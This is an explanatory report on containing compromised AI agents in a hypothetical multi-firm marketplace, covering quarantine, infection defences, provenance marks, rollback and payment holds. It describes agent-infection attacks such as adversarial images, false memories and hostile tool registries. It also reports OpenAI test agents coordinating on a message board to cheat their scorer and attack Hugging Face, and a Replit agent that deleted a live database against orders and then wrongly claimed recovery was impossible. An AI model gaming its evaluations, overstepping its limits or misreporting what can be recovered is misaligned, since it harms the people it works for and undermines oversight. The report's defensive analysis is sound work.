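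Blocking only the direct dependents of AG-01 would have caught AG-05 and AG-07 and missed the other four. The whole path matters because an agent can depend on AG-01 indirectly. AG-10 uses the output of AG-04, which is healthy, but also that of AG-05, which uses the output of AG-01. The number of blocked agents depends on which agent fails. If AG-03 had failed instead, the same rule would have blocked only three.

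An agent's own risk score doesn't affect whether the rule blocks it. If it did, the most powerful agents would always be in quarantine, even when nothing was wrong. Narayanan and Nagaraj use a separate score to measure how exposed an agent is to the failure. It adds 15 points for each failed agent upstream and 5 for each blocked one, so AG-10 gains 20 points and AG-15 gains 25.

Two of the six blocked agents, AG-05 and AG-10, are safety checks. Without them, the institution would lose, during an incident, its warnings about excessive positions. It would need backups that don't use AG-01's output, or people to do the checks by hand.

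The simulation confirms that the rule works as defined, but not that errors spread this way in practice. It ran no language models, and its designers altered the behaviour of only the seven agents that failed or were blocked. Some real dependent agents might ignore a bad input, and blocking them would waste their work.

The rule also suits pipelines better than marketplaces. It requires a graph without loops, which Narayanan and Nagaraj get by treating each repetition of a loop as a separate agent. In the marketplace, agents write to each other freely, so almost every agent is downstream of almost every other. Following every link would isolate nearly all 1,000 agents.

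### Stopping an infectious image among 128 agents

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) tested a defence on 128 agents that chatted in random pairs for 64 rounds. In each pair, one agent chose an image from its album of ten and asked a question about it. The other answered and saved the image. An attacker had given four agents an image altered to make agents produce harmful output and keep choosing it, which spread it to their partners.

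If p is the share of infected agents in round t, the expected share in the next round is

p_{t+1} = p_t + ½ × a × p_t × (1 − p_t) − c × p_t.

Here a is the chance that an infected agent infects a healthy partner, and c is the chance that an infected agent recovers by itself. The factor of ½ appears because images pass only from the agent that asks to the one that answers. When few agents are infected, the infection grows if a is more than twice c. A defence can therefore work by making transmission less likely or recovery more likely.

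The defence has each agent rehearse future conversations while playing several characters. A healthy agent chooses varied images and gives varied answers, while an infected one keeps choosing the same image. If the agent's images and answers both vary little, the software treats it as infected. When the agent's behaviour has just changed sharply, the software deletes the newest item from the agent's album and chat history. Otherwise, it repeatedly splits the album in half and tests each part until it finds a group of at most three images that includes the bad one, then deletes that group.

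The infection reached over 95% of agents when there was no defence, but no more than 5.47% (seven agents) were ever infected when the defence was in place. In two of the attack settings, the test detected 92% and 96% of infected agents and wrongly flagged 6.7% of healthy ones. A false alarm does little harm here, because the agent loses a few images and keeps running.

An earlier defence tried to cure infected agents by spreading a second image that was more contagious than the harmful one. In most settings nearly every agent still became infected at some point, and the cured agents kept choosing the cure image, so their conversations became similar. Ma and colleagues' method kept conversations about as varied as those in a healthy population.

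The agents in these experiments were mostly small models chatting about pictures, and the test for infection depends on infected agents becoming repetitive. A buying agent deceived into changing only the account number it pays would still compare prices and choose among suppliers, so the test might miss it.

### Finding infected agents through their connections

Zhou and colleagues distinguish between agents that an attacker controls and agents that the controlled ones have persuaded. Many earlier defences dealt only with the attacker-controlled agents. When tested, this approach left the persuaded agents spreading false information. After three rounds of discussion, the attack success rate was 11% higher in memory attacks and 30% higher in tool attacks than when the defence covered both groups.

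Their own system replaces an attacking agent with a copy of a healthy one, and uses a language model to remove harmful content from the replies of persuaded agents. The table shows the share of agents that behaved wrongly after three rounds. The middle column is for *G-Safeguard*, which cuts the outgoing links of suspected agents. All agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small OpenAI model.

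| Attack | No defence | Links cut | Agents replaced or corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tool use | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| False memories | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |
| Misleading prompts, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Misleading prompts, general knowledge | 41.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| Misleading prompts, maths | 18.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Repairing agents seems to protect useful work better than cutting them off. In the memory attack, a majority of agents reached the right answer in 96.7% of tasks with Zhou and colleagues' system, compared with 83.3% when links were cut and 63.3% with no defence. The system increased the text the models read by 7.2% and the text they wrote by 9.3%.

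The new system did worse than a rival defence on a larger model, Qwen3-235B, where tool attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time with the new system and 0.3% with the rival. The detector also needs labelled examples of attacks for training, and it must process at least one round of conversation before it can act.

The gains were smaller in larger networks. With 20 agents, the share behaving wrongly after three rounds fell from 20.9% to 9.1%. With 50, it fell from 17.3% to 9.2%, leaving four to five misbehaving agents that could restart an outbreak if they kept their access.

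Some of these tests also assume knowledge that a firm wouldn't have. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) follows earlier work in labelling the three agents with the highest anomaly scores as attackers. This rule isolates three agents whether none or 320 are compromised. The marketplace needs a score threshold instead, which will produce false alarms.

### Quarantine at minute 60

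Suppose the firms combine payment records, behaviour and contacts into a test that catches 90% of compromised agents and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. At minute 60 the results are:

| | Isolated | Left running |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised (320) | 288 | 32 |
| Healthy (680) | 34 | 646 |

The quarantine delays $6,800 of honest purchases every ten minutes and immediately reduces the diverted payments from $64,000 to $6,400 per interval. But if the notice is still circulating, the 32 missed agents can grow back to 320 in

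10 × log₂(320/32) ≈ 33 minutes.

Even this temporary success would prevent most of the loss. With the spread counted in ten-minute steps, the missed agents would divert another $44,800 by minute 90, bringing the total loss to about $108,000, compared with $455,000 without the quarantine.

The firms shouldn't wait 33 minutes before testing again. By minute 70, the 32 compromised agents would have become 64, and a second test would leave about six. By minute 80, those would have become about 13, and a third test would leave one. Together, the three rounds would isolate about 94 healthy agents. If compromised agents double between tests, the outbreak will shrink as long as each test catches more than half of them.

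This assumes that each test has a fresh chance of catching an agent that the last one missed. If the 32 escaped because they use a messaging channel the firms can't see, repeating the test won't find them. Each round should therefore add new evidence, such as a call to the supplier or a check of every stored bank account.

All forty firms would also have to test and clean up their agents together, because compromised agents at a single firm that refused could restart the outbreak. The marketplace could suspend a firm that refused, but it couldn't inspect that firm's agents.

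### Removing the cause and preventing reinfection

An agent can be healthy when it leaves isolation and compromised again within minutes. *LLM agents security duality*, a 2026 survey, reports research in which attacks that reached agents' memory had long-lasting malicious effects. The danger is greater when several agents share a memory. Suppose one agent saved the thief's account number in its firm's supplier list. When the firm releases its 25 agents, they all read the list and start paying the thief. From there, the outbreak could reach 320 agents in about 37 minutes.

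Agents can also be compromised through tool registries, which are catalogues where they find software to use. An agent that installs a harmful tool can be compromised without receiving any message. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that public registries already contain hostile extensions for agents, though this doesn't mean that the extensions spread by themselves. In the marketplace, a fake tool for looking up bank details could mislead agents long after the firms had deleted every copy of the notice.

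The same analysis recommends rebuilding agents' stored state, turning off synchronisation and automatic forwarding, and restoring from protected backups. These measures can work even if nobody fully understands what triggers the harmful behaviour. The firms should clean shared stores before releasing any agent, and the backup must date from before the notice arrived. Repairing the records that agents changed in the meantime is a separate task.

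Warnings may help returning agents resist the notice. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studied ideas that spread from agent to agent. In its experiments, explicit warnings in an agent's standing instructions made it completely immune. Agents with a task were also less likely to pass on an infection than agents without specific instructions, mainly because the task distracted them. In many cases, a healthy agent cured an infected one by persuading it to rewrite its instructions.

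The firms could add a warning about the false notice to every agent's instructions. They shouldn't send it as an ordinary message, because agents would have no more reason to believe it than to believe the notice. A warning about one notice might not protect against a reworded version. Distraction would probably protect buying agents less well, because a message about a supplier's bank details is part of their job.

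### Provenance marks

A provenance mark is a label that records where a piece of information came from and which agents have handled it. In the marketplace, the mark on a change of bank details would name the account that first sent it, and a digital signature would prove that the sender controlled that account. The payment software could then refuse any change that lacked the supplier's signature, whatever the agent concluded from the text.

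Marks also make contact tracing much faster. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes an auditable chain linking source data to actions and their effects, with an entry for each handoff between agents. With such a record, the firms could search for every message, memory and payment that came from the notice, instead of isolating every agent that had received a message from a compromised one.

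The software has to attach the marks, because they can be lost when agents summarise and rephrase what they read. A simple method is to copy the marks from everything an agent has read onto everything it writes. But if each marked agent sends a message to five new agents at every step, a mark can spread from one agent to more than 1,000 in four steps (6⁴ = 1,296), and it soon becomes useless for telling agents apart. Recording which specific claim prompted each action would be more useful, although the software can't always identify that claim.

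A valid signature also proves only which account sent a message, so a thief who has taken over the supplier's account can send a false notice with a valid signature. The firms would still need to call the supplier before accepting a change of bank details, but they could use the signature to identify which other messages to distrust.

### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

The message board that OpenAI's agents built in July 2026 resulted from a failure of isolation. According to METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour with help from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, the cybersecurity tests launched tens of thousands of agents in separate environments, but the agents shared a service that did not keep their activity separate. Some agents, many of which had been given impossible tasks by mistake, noticed each other through this service.

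METR gives this timeline, using Coordinated Universal Time:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 8 | An agent starts the main board in the evening, and over 50 agents join within hours |
| July 10–11 | OpenAI launches more sets of agents, and many of them find the board |
| July 11 | The attack on Hugging Face begins, and about 700 agents take part |
| July 12 | Activity declines after many of the agents' runs end |

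Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the about 1,200 that used the board were 6% of them, so checking a few agents at random might have found nothing unusual. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the tests' automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it, and one way they tried to find out was by attacking Hugging Face.

Isolating the most active agent would probably not have ended the incident. METR estimates that one coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had received work that originated with it. The agents also had other ways of communicating, including a board that was about five hours older than the main one.

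Greenblatt, one of the investigators, notes in a summary (2026) that the investigation didn't cover the boards that agents had used in training since May, or the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. METR relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, and it warns that these systems were often unreliable and that its data didn't include all of the agents' communication. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR states that any redactions important to the conclusions are noted in the report.

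Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* concludes that testing agents one at a time can miss what they can do together. An isolation test should therefore run many agents at once, using every service they will share. Testers could give one agent a harmless code word and check whether it turns up in any other agent's records. A single match would prove that the agents weren't separate, but they could still be connected even if testers found none.

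OpenAI later paused some of its training, but it didn't disclose the attack until the Tuesday after Hugging Face made it public on July 16, as Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports. Contact tracing should cover both the operator's own agents and the outside systems they reached, so that the operator can warn the owners of those systems while there is still time to revoke credentials and preserve evidence.

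## Undoing changes to data, software and records

Isolating the deceived agents doesn't undo the changes they have already made. By minute 60 they have made 315 diverted payments. Suppose that with each payment, the agent also marked the order record as paid and wrote the thief's account number into it, reserved stock at the supplier's warehouse, and emailed the supplier to say the money was on its way. The firms then have 945 changes to undo, three for each payment, besides trying to recover the money.

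### Checkpoints and compensating actions

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state. Restoring it undoes every later change, including those nobody has noticed. But it works only on systems that the operator can save and overwrite in full, and it undoes good changes along with bad ones. If the marketplace restored its order database to minute 0, it would remove the 315 false entries but also 5,685 correct ones, which record about $1.1 million of purchases.

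Compensating actions reverse chosen changes one at a time. Systems usually organise them using the saga pattern, a database technique from 1987. Databases normally group changes into transactions, so that either all the changes take effect or none do. To guarantee this, a database may have to lock the records until the job ends, which is impractical if the job takes hours or involves several companies. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga instead splits the job into short transactions and gives each one an operation that can undo its side effects. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensations for the third, second and first steps, in that order.

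*Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the all-or-nothing idea to an agent's whole task. The task becomes final only if the agent has met the required conditions and kept the system's data consistent. Otherwise, the system must roll back or compensate for the intermediate effects so that no invalid ones remain. Even one email sent during the task can prevent the system from meeting this standard, because a sent email can't be reliably undone.

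### Undoing one diverted purchase

The agent changed the order record first, then reserved ten units of stock, then sent the email. The firm undoes these steps in reverse.

| Effect | How the firm undoes it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Email to the supplier | Sends a correction | The supplier has already shipped the goods |
| Reservation of ten units | Releases the stock | Another buyer found none available and went elsewhere |
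| Order record | Writes back the old status and account number | Other agents have copied the false entry |

The firm deals with the email first because the supplier may act on it at any moment. It then releases the reserved stock before restoring the order record, because releasing the stock requires the reservation number in that record, and restoring the record would erase it.

Only the record returns exactly to its earlier state. Releasing the stock makes the warehouse's ten units available again but doesn't bring back the buyer who left. The supplier has still seen the first email, even after the correction, and if the goods have shipped, the firm has to return or pay for them. Recovering the $200 requires separate action.

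### What to record before an action

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* defines rollback as an operation with three inputs:

- the agent's current state, σ
- the checkpoint to return to, σ₀
- a transcript, C, of every operation with side effects that the agent carried out between the two

The software runs the inverse of each operation in C, where an inverse exists, and outputs the restored state σ₀. If C contains o₁, o₂ and o₃, a saga runs

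o₃⁻¹, then o₂⁻¹, then o₁⁻¹.

Rollback reverses actions only "where an inverse exists", so its output does not mean that every effect has been undone. The agent can be back in state σ₀ while the supplier still has the false email.

Just before an action takes effect, the architecture requires the system to save a checkpoint, the full content of the call and an idempotency token, which is an identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request. If the firm asks the warehouse to release ten units and the connection drops before the reply arrives, the firm can't safely ask again without a token, because a second request might release ten units that belong to another order. If the warehouse has already handled the request, the token lets it recognise the repeat and do nothing.

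The system should also save the reply to each call, which is where the reservation number comes from, and the version of each record before and after the change. The firm can use the earlier version to restore the old values and the later one to check whether anyone has edited the record since.

In this architecture, a rule that authorises an action also authorises its compensation. That is sensible, but the firms have just revoked the deceived agents' credentials, so separate software with its own account has to run the compensations. The architecture requires explicit permission in advance for any action that has no compensation.

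Saving a checkpoint before every action takes more resources as the agent's context grows, so the paper recommends storing only what has changed since the last checkpoint. It measures the policy engine that makes the decisions but leaves testing the whole system with live agents to later work.

### Who writes the compensations

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* notes that agents in common frameworks, when told to recover from a failed step, try to infer how from the conversation and the tool descriptions. The paper's method instead finds a compensating operation for each tool operation. This seems safer, because an agent that has misunderstood an action may also misunderstand how to reverse it.

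*POLAR* (2026) describes two other systems. SagaLLM creates the compensating actions while building the workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS divides its repair work into limited transactions and keeps a stack of the actions it has taken. A measure of severity determines whether each transaction stands, and an "undo agent" reverses those that don't. *POLAR* criticizes both systems because people can audit the rollbacks only after they have run. In the marketplace, a firm would want to read the list of 945 reversals before they run, because a mistake in it could damage honest orders.

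### How rarely agents' systems can undo anything

Of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents*, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 included any form of rollback. Even fewer can reverse an outside effect.

The exact number is uncertain. When a second person classified 236 of the works, the two coders between them marked 19 as having rollback, but they agreed on only 11. Even if the true total were several times higher, rollback would still be rare in the surveyed works. The survey counts published works, though, and commercial databases and workflow software have had recovery functions for decades.

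More seriously, none of the 27 works reports how often recovery succeeds, how much information it loses or what resources it requires. Suitable tests are also scarce. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* could not study side effects with one benchmark because the benchmark's tasks only read data.

### Experiments with rewinding agents

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing measurements for software work. It describes a system that saves a checkpoint of the agent's context (the text the model is working from) and the files in its working folder at each call to the model. If the agent gets stuck, it can view up to 80 checkpoints, choose one and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores that checkpoint and adds the note.

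They tested it on 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements that all applied to the same set of files. A program checked each submission and reported the first failed requirement to the agent. A run ended if the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row. The table shows the share of assignments completed with two OpenAI models, averaged over three runs.

| Strategy after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
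|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue, with a small model vetoing unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Rewind to a chosen checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

For the smaller model, the difference in completed assignments between rewinding and starting again was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks, rewinding succeeded 83.1% of the time, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for starting again. The gain was smaller than on the 82 assignments, many of which involved operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, such as deleting a database column. This suggests that the results depend heavily on the tasks.

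One assignment shows the difference between restoring and compensating. An agent ran a tool with the wrong setting, which overwrote six test files that were supposed to be broken. The agent that continued from there made new broken files that produced the right errors, but it failed because their contents differed from the originals. The agent that started again recovered the files each time but lost its earlier repairs, and it did not complete the assignment in 26 restarts. The agent that rewound to the step just before the mistake kept its repairs and met all ten requirements.

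Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. When the system restored the agent's context but not the files, GPT-5.4 completed only 43.9% of assignments, compared with 62.2% without rewinding. Without the note, it completed 51.2%. A partial rollback can therefore be worse than none. In the marketplace, an agent whose memory was rolled back by an hour, but whose records were not, would find orders marked as paid that it did not remember paying. It might reasonably conclude that someone else had paid them, even though the supplier had received nothing.

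The system restores only the working folder. It doesn't undo network requests or changes to outside services, and it doesn't restore a few things inside the folder, such as files containing secrets. Connecting it to each of the three agent frameworks tested took 150 to 300 lines of code. Zhuang and colleagues don't report how much time or computing the system adds.

These agents also had a program that told them when they had failed. A deceived buying agent gets no such message, so it would have no reason to rewind. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, address this by having a second model review the agent's work at intervals, whether or not the agent asks. The reviewer rates the urgency of the next review, ρ, from 0 to 1, and the number of steps until then is

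L = L_min + (1 − ρ) × (L_max − L_min).

If the limits were 5 and 25 steps, an urgency of 0.8 would lead to another review after 9 steps. When the reviewer decides to roll back, the system looks for the latest checkpoint that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, to preserve as much good work as possible. For a buying agent, this would be the last checkpoint before it read the false notice.

Their system also separates lessons that remain true after a rollback from claims that don't. The agent can keep "This warehouse closes at six" in its memory but not "I have reserved ten units", because the rollback may have released the units.

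The method raised the average success rate on three sets of long tasks by up to 6.57 percentage points over the alternatives. Zhuang and colleagues found a larger gain, but they used different tasks and alternatives, so we can't tell from these results which system is better. The reviews and the search for a checkpoint require extra model calls, which add to the cost even of tasks that would have succeeded without them.

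### Holding effects back until the task is complete

An email is easier to cancel before it is sent. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the agent work on restorable local data but holds outside effects until it has checked the task as a whole. The system would hold the deceived agent's email, reservation and payment together, and the firm could discard all three if the check failed.

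The deceived agent's steps are consistent with each other, so a system that checks only for consistency would approve them. It would stop them if it also compared the account number with the supplier's registered details.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) adds protection against agents that interfere with one another. Its software records what each agent reads and changes, and makes a task final only when no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. If the task fails, the software discards the effects it has held back and, where possible, compensates for those that have already reached outside systems. When the researchers introduced faults into typical agent tasks, the software left fewer partial effects behind. It added only microseconds to each tool call, a negligible amount compared with the tool's own running time. The main drawback is delay, because a supplier who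 needs a reservation now may not get it until the whole task has passed its check.

Mohammadi and colleagues say their software stops irreversible actions from escaping if it has classified them correctly. Classifying them correctly is hard, as the disagreements over Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels showed.

### Why rollback fails

**Other agents have acted on the bad record.** Suppose an order is wrongly marked as paid, so an accounts agent closes the invoice and a planning agent then cancels a backup order with another supplier. Restoring the order record does not reopen the invoice or reinstate the backup order. *Always-On Agents* describes a design that first withdraws everything derived from a bad record and then republishes only what passes a check. This stops agents from using the false information during the repair, but it works only if the agents' summaries have kept the provenance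 marks.

Following the consequences also leads to decisions that software can't make. The backup supplier may have sold its stock by now or may want a higher price, so someone at the firm has to decide whether to reinstate the order. The firm can't assume the old state is right just because it came first.

**Restoring an old version can erase later legitimate changes.** Suppose the deceived agent saved version 7 of an order at minute 42, and an employee corrected the delivery address in version 8 at minute 55. Restoring version 6 would remove both the thief's account number and the corrected address. The firm can avoid this by restoring only the fields the agent changed. It should first check that nobody has edited those fields since, and send any conflict to a person. The Five-Plane architecture proposes this kind of conflict detection for agents working at the same time, but doesn't specify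 how it should work.

**The compensating action fails.** A warehouse may refuse to release stock it has already packed, or its system may be down. If each of the 945 reversals had a 2% chance of failing independently, each purchase would have a

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

chance of being only partly undone, which amounts to about 19 of the 315 purchases. Trying again would fix most temporary faults but not a parcel that has left the building. The firm needs a list of the failures and someone to deal with them, because a half-undone purchase can look complete in every system that the firm happens to check.

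**The agent repeats an action that nobody undid.** An agent that resumes from a checkpoint tends to word its requests slightly differently, so an outside service may treat a repeated request as new. *Always-On Agents* reports that this can duplicate irreversible effects and restore permissions the agent has already used. For example, if a manager approves a single $200 payment, an agent restored to the moment after the approval could make the payment twice.

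AgentRewind avoids part of this problem by reading the steps before the checkpoint from its log instead of running them again. But the rollback doesn't undo anything the agent did outside the folder after the checkpoint, and the agent may do it again on its second attempt. The rollback must therefore leave the log of outside effects intact, and the payment software should check that log before accepting a new request.

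A backup offers little protection if an agent can use the same credential to delete both the data and the backup. AgentRewind stores its file history outside the working folder, which protects the history from accidents within that folder, but an agent with wider access to the machine might still find it. For important data, at least one copy should be in an account that no agent's credentials can change.

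The age of the copy also matters. The marketplace handles 144,000 purchases a day, so with one backup each night, a deletion at a random time would lose 72,000 purchase records on average. The firms could rebuild many of them from bank statements and suppliers' records, but that might take weeks. A continuous log of changes reduces the loss to the last few seconds, provided the agents can't alter or delete the log either.

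### A deleted production database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit, which provides software for building apps, deleted the live database of an app that the software investor Jason Lemkin was developing. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin described the incident in public posts as it unfolded. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it ran a destructive command.

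The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried the platform's rollback function anyway, and it restored the data. If he had believed the agent, he might not have recovered it. An operator should check the backup system, or ask the company that runs it, to find out what can be recovered, because the agent that caused the damage may be wrong about that too.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was automatically separating development databases from live ones. This was probably more important than any improvement to the rollback function, because an agent without access to the live database can't delete it, even if it ignores an instruction to make no changes. Lemkin was also lucky that the damage was obvious. If the agent had altered a few hundred records instead of deleting them all, he might have noticed only after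 other people had relied on them.

### Whether easy undo encourages risk

A firm that can reverse its agents' mistakes has a good reason to give them more freedom. Requiring a person to approve every change to an order record would be wasteful if the firm could restore any record in seconds. But the firm might also extend the same freedom to actions it can't reverse, or allow so many more actions that the total damage rises.

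If agents take N actions, a share p of them cause harm, each harmful action costs L, and rollback repairs a share r of that cost, the expected damage left over is

N × p × L × (1 − r).

With r = 0.9, rollback cuts the damage by 90%. The firm loses all of this benefit if it responds by allowing ten times as many equally risky actions, or by dropping a check that had been preventing 90% of mistakes.

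It is unclear whether firms behave this way. Zhuang et al. and Yu et al. measured how well agents completed tasks, not how much access people gave them. The same worry arises with refunds, which may make buyers less careful, but evidence about shoppers may not apply to engineers who set permissions.

In the experiments with GPT-5.4, agents that could rewind completed 87.8% of their assignments, while those with a safety reviewer completed 34.1%. The reviewer was a small model that also blocked an action whenever its own reply was unreadable, so a better one might lower the completion rate far less. Removing the reviewer because of these figures and relying on rewinding could be reasonable for files in a test folder. For a buying agent it would be a mistake, because rewinding can't recover a payment that the reviewer could have stopped.

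A firm can limit the problem by setting permissions separately for each kind of action. It could let agents edit order records freely, cap the amount of stock they can reserve, and hold every email about bank details until a person has read it. It should also base these permissions on how often its recovery drills succeed, since people may rely on an untested undo function that fails to restore their data.

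## Reversing payments and trades

After the firms have corrected their order records and released the reserved stock, they are still missing the $63,000 from the 315 diverted payments. A firm can't restore its bank balance from a backup, because other institutions hold part of the record. The amount it recovers depends on how far each payment has travelled and whether anyone solvent has promised to refund it.

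### Where a payment can still be cancelled

A card payment has three main stages, and Visa's rulebook (2024) has separate rules for each, as well as for reversals and disputes. In authorisation, the buyer's bank confirms that the buyer has enough money or credit and reserves the amount. In clearing, the seller's bank submits the final amount and the card network works out what each bank owes. In settlement, the banks pay each other, often a day or more after the purchase.

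Before submitting the payment for clearing, the seller can cancel it, and the buyer's bank releases the reserved amount. After submission, the money has to be sent back through a compensating action, either a refund, which the seller makes voluntarily, or a chargeback, which the buyer's bank demands.

A payment is final once nobody can undo it without the recipient's consent or a legal order. Instant payment systems complete every stage within seconds, so there is no time to cancel a payment unless a hold period delays it.

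The marketplace should control the delay itself, by keeping each payment instruction in its own queue and sending it to the bank only when the hold ends. A card seller chooses when to collect an authorised payment, so a thief posing as a seller would collect immediately. Holding the instruction works even for payment methods that allow no reversal, because the money hasn't left yet.

### Who can reverse each kind of payment

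The table gives the usual rules. US rules apply to the ACH system, which handles routine bank transfers in batches, and to wires, which banks send individually.

| Method | Who can reverse a completed payment | Time limit | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | The buyer's bank, through a chargeback | About 120 days for most disputes | Fraud, non-delivery, faulty goods, processing errors |
| ACH transfer | The sender or its bank | Five banking days | Duplicate payment, wrong amount, wrong recipient, wrong date |
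| Wire | The recipient's bank, if it agrees | No fixed period | Unauthorised payments and some mistakes |
| Instant payment | The recipient, after a request | No fixed period | Whatever the recipient accepts |
| Stablecoin | The issuer can freeze the coins | While the thief still holds them | Legal orders and the issuer's own policy |
| Other blockchain transfer | Nobody, unless the network's operators change its software or records | None | None |

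Cards protect buyers best because the seller's bank has agreed to cover a chargeback even if the seller has disappeared. That bank therefore has a reason to check sellers before accepting them. Nobody makes a similar promise for most bank transfers. A sender's bank can ask for a diverted transfer back, but if the thief has emptied the account, the request usually recovers nothing.

Some regulators have added protection that the payment systems lack. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether a payee's name matches the account number before sending a transfer. The check would often expose a false notice about new bank details, provided someone acts on the mismatch. UK rules that took effect in October 2024 require banks to reimburse people up to £85,000 if they are tricked into sending an instant transfer. The rules also cover charities and very small businesses,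 but most of the forty firms would probably be too large.

Businesses generally have fewer rights than consumers. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains that under US state law, a bank and a business customer can agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment usually binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A deceived agent with valid credentials would pass the procedure.

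Stablecoins are digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for ordinary currency, usually dollars. Circle and Tether, which issue the two largest, can block an address from moving its coins. Freezing a thief's address stops the thief from spending the coins but doesn't return them to the victim, and it comes too late if the thief has already exchanged them for a cryptocurrency that has no issuer to freeze it.

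### A twenty-minute hold at minute 60

Suppose the marketplace had held every payment for twenty minutes. When the firms discovered the fraud at minute 60, the 80 + 160 = 240 payments from the last two intervals, worth $48,000, would still have been in the queue, and the marketplace would have cancelled them all. The other 75 payments, worth $15,000, would already have gone to the thief, and recovering that money would have depended on disputes.

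The hold saves 76% of the money although it covers only a third of the hour, because an outbreak that doubles every ten minutes puts most of its losses in the last few minutes. If the firms cancel at minute t and the hold lasts h minutes, the loss that remains is whatever it was h minutes earlier:

$1,000 × (2^((t−h)/10) − 1).

| Hold period | Payments cancelled | Money saved | Left to disputes | Money waiting on a normal day |
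|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | $63,000 | $0 |
| 10 minutes | 160 | $32,000 | $31,000 | $200,000 |
| 20 minutes | 240 | $48,000 | $15,000 | $400,000 |
| 30 minutes | 280 | $56,000 | $7,000 | $600,000 |
| 60 minutes | 315 | $63,000 | $0 | $1.2 million |

Each extra ten minutes of hold cuts the amount left to disputes by about half, so the first twenty minutes save far more than the next forty. But a hold only helps if someone notices the fraud before the hold ends. If the firms need ten more minutes to confirm their suspicion, the 80 oldest queued payments go out in the meantime and the amount left to disputes rises to $31,000. The marketplace can prevent this by stopping the countdown on suspicious payments as soon as an alarm sounds.

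Holds work best when the alarm comes early. The breaker set to trip when one new payee receives 2% of payments would do so at minute 30, after $7,000 had been diverted. With a twenty-minute hold, $6,000 of that would still be in the queue.

What happens to the remaining 75 payments depends on how the agents paid. If they used cards, the firms could claim that the goods never arrived, and the thief's bank would have to cover successful claims. If they used instant transfers, the first payment may have left the queue up to 40 minutes ago, long enough for the money to have moved several times. The firms would do best to call the receiving bank immediately, before assembling a complete list.

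### What a hold costs honest buyers and sellers

On a normal day, a twenty-minute hold keeps $400,000 of legitimate payments waiting at any moment. The interest on that money is only about $88 a day at 8% a year. Lost sales matter much more, because some sellers won't reserve stock or hold a price until the money arrives.

Suppose 1% of purchases fall through for this reason, and each was worth $10 more to the buyer than the next best offer. With 144,000 purchases a day, the hold costs

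144,000 × 0.01 × $10 = $14,400 a day.

At that price, it would pay for itself only if an outbreak like this one happened every three or four days.

Holding only payments to new payees is much cheaper. If these make up 2% of payments, the cost falls to $288 a day, and one outbreak every five and a half months would justify it. The hold would still catch all 240 payments, since they all go to a new account. A thief could get around it by opening the account months earlier and making a few genuine sales first. The hold should therefore also cover any supplier whose bank details have recently changed, however long it has been on the marketplace.

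UK law takes a similarly targeted approach. Since October 2024, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud has been able to delay a transfer for up to four business days while it investigates. That delay seems reasonable for a few suspicious payments, though it would be too disruptive if applied to every payment.

### How agent-payment schemes record consent

Card networks and technology companies have designed schemes for payments by agents, mostly to establish what the user authorised. So far, not many people use them. Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reports that agents make few consumer card purchases, and that JPMorgan Chase has been blocking agents whose users gave them card details.

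Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is now being developed at the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a linked payment mandate covers how it may pay. If the user is present, they approve the exact order. If not, they sign an open mandate that sets limits, and the agent later uses its own key to sign a closed mandate for a particular purchase. The seller and the payment firms check the purchase against the limits and return signed receipts.

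AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists possible limits on the payee, the amount, the total budget and the dates. It assumes that nobody can reliably stop hostile text from misleading an agent, so it requires ordinary software to check the limits. In the marketplace, a mandate that named the firm's existing suppliers should block payments to an unknown payee. But AP2 identifies a payee by an ID, a name and optionally a website, not by a bank account, so someone would still need to check that the account behind the ID belonged to the supplier.

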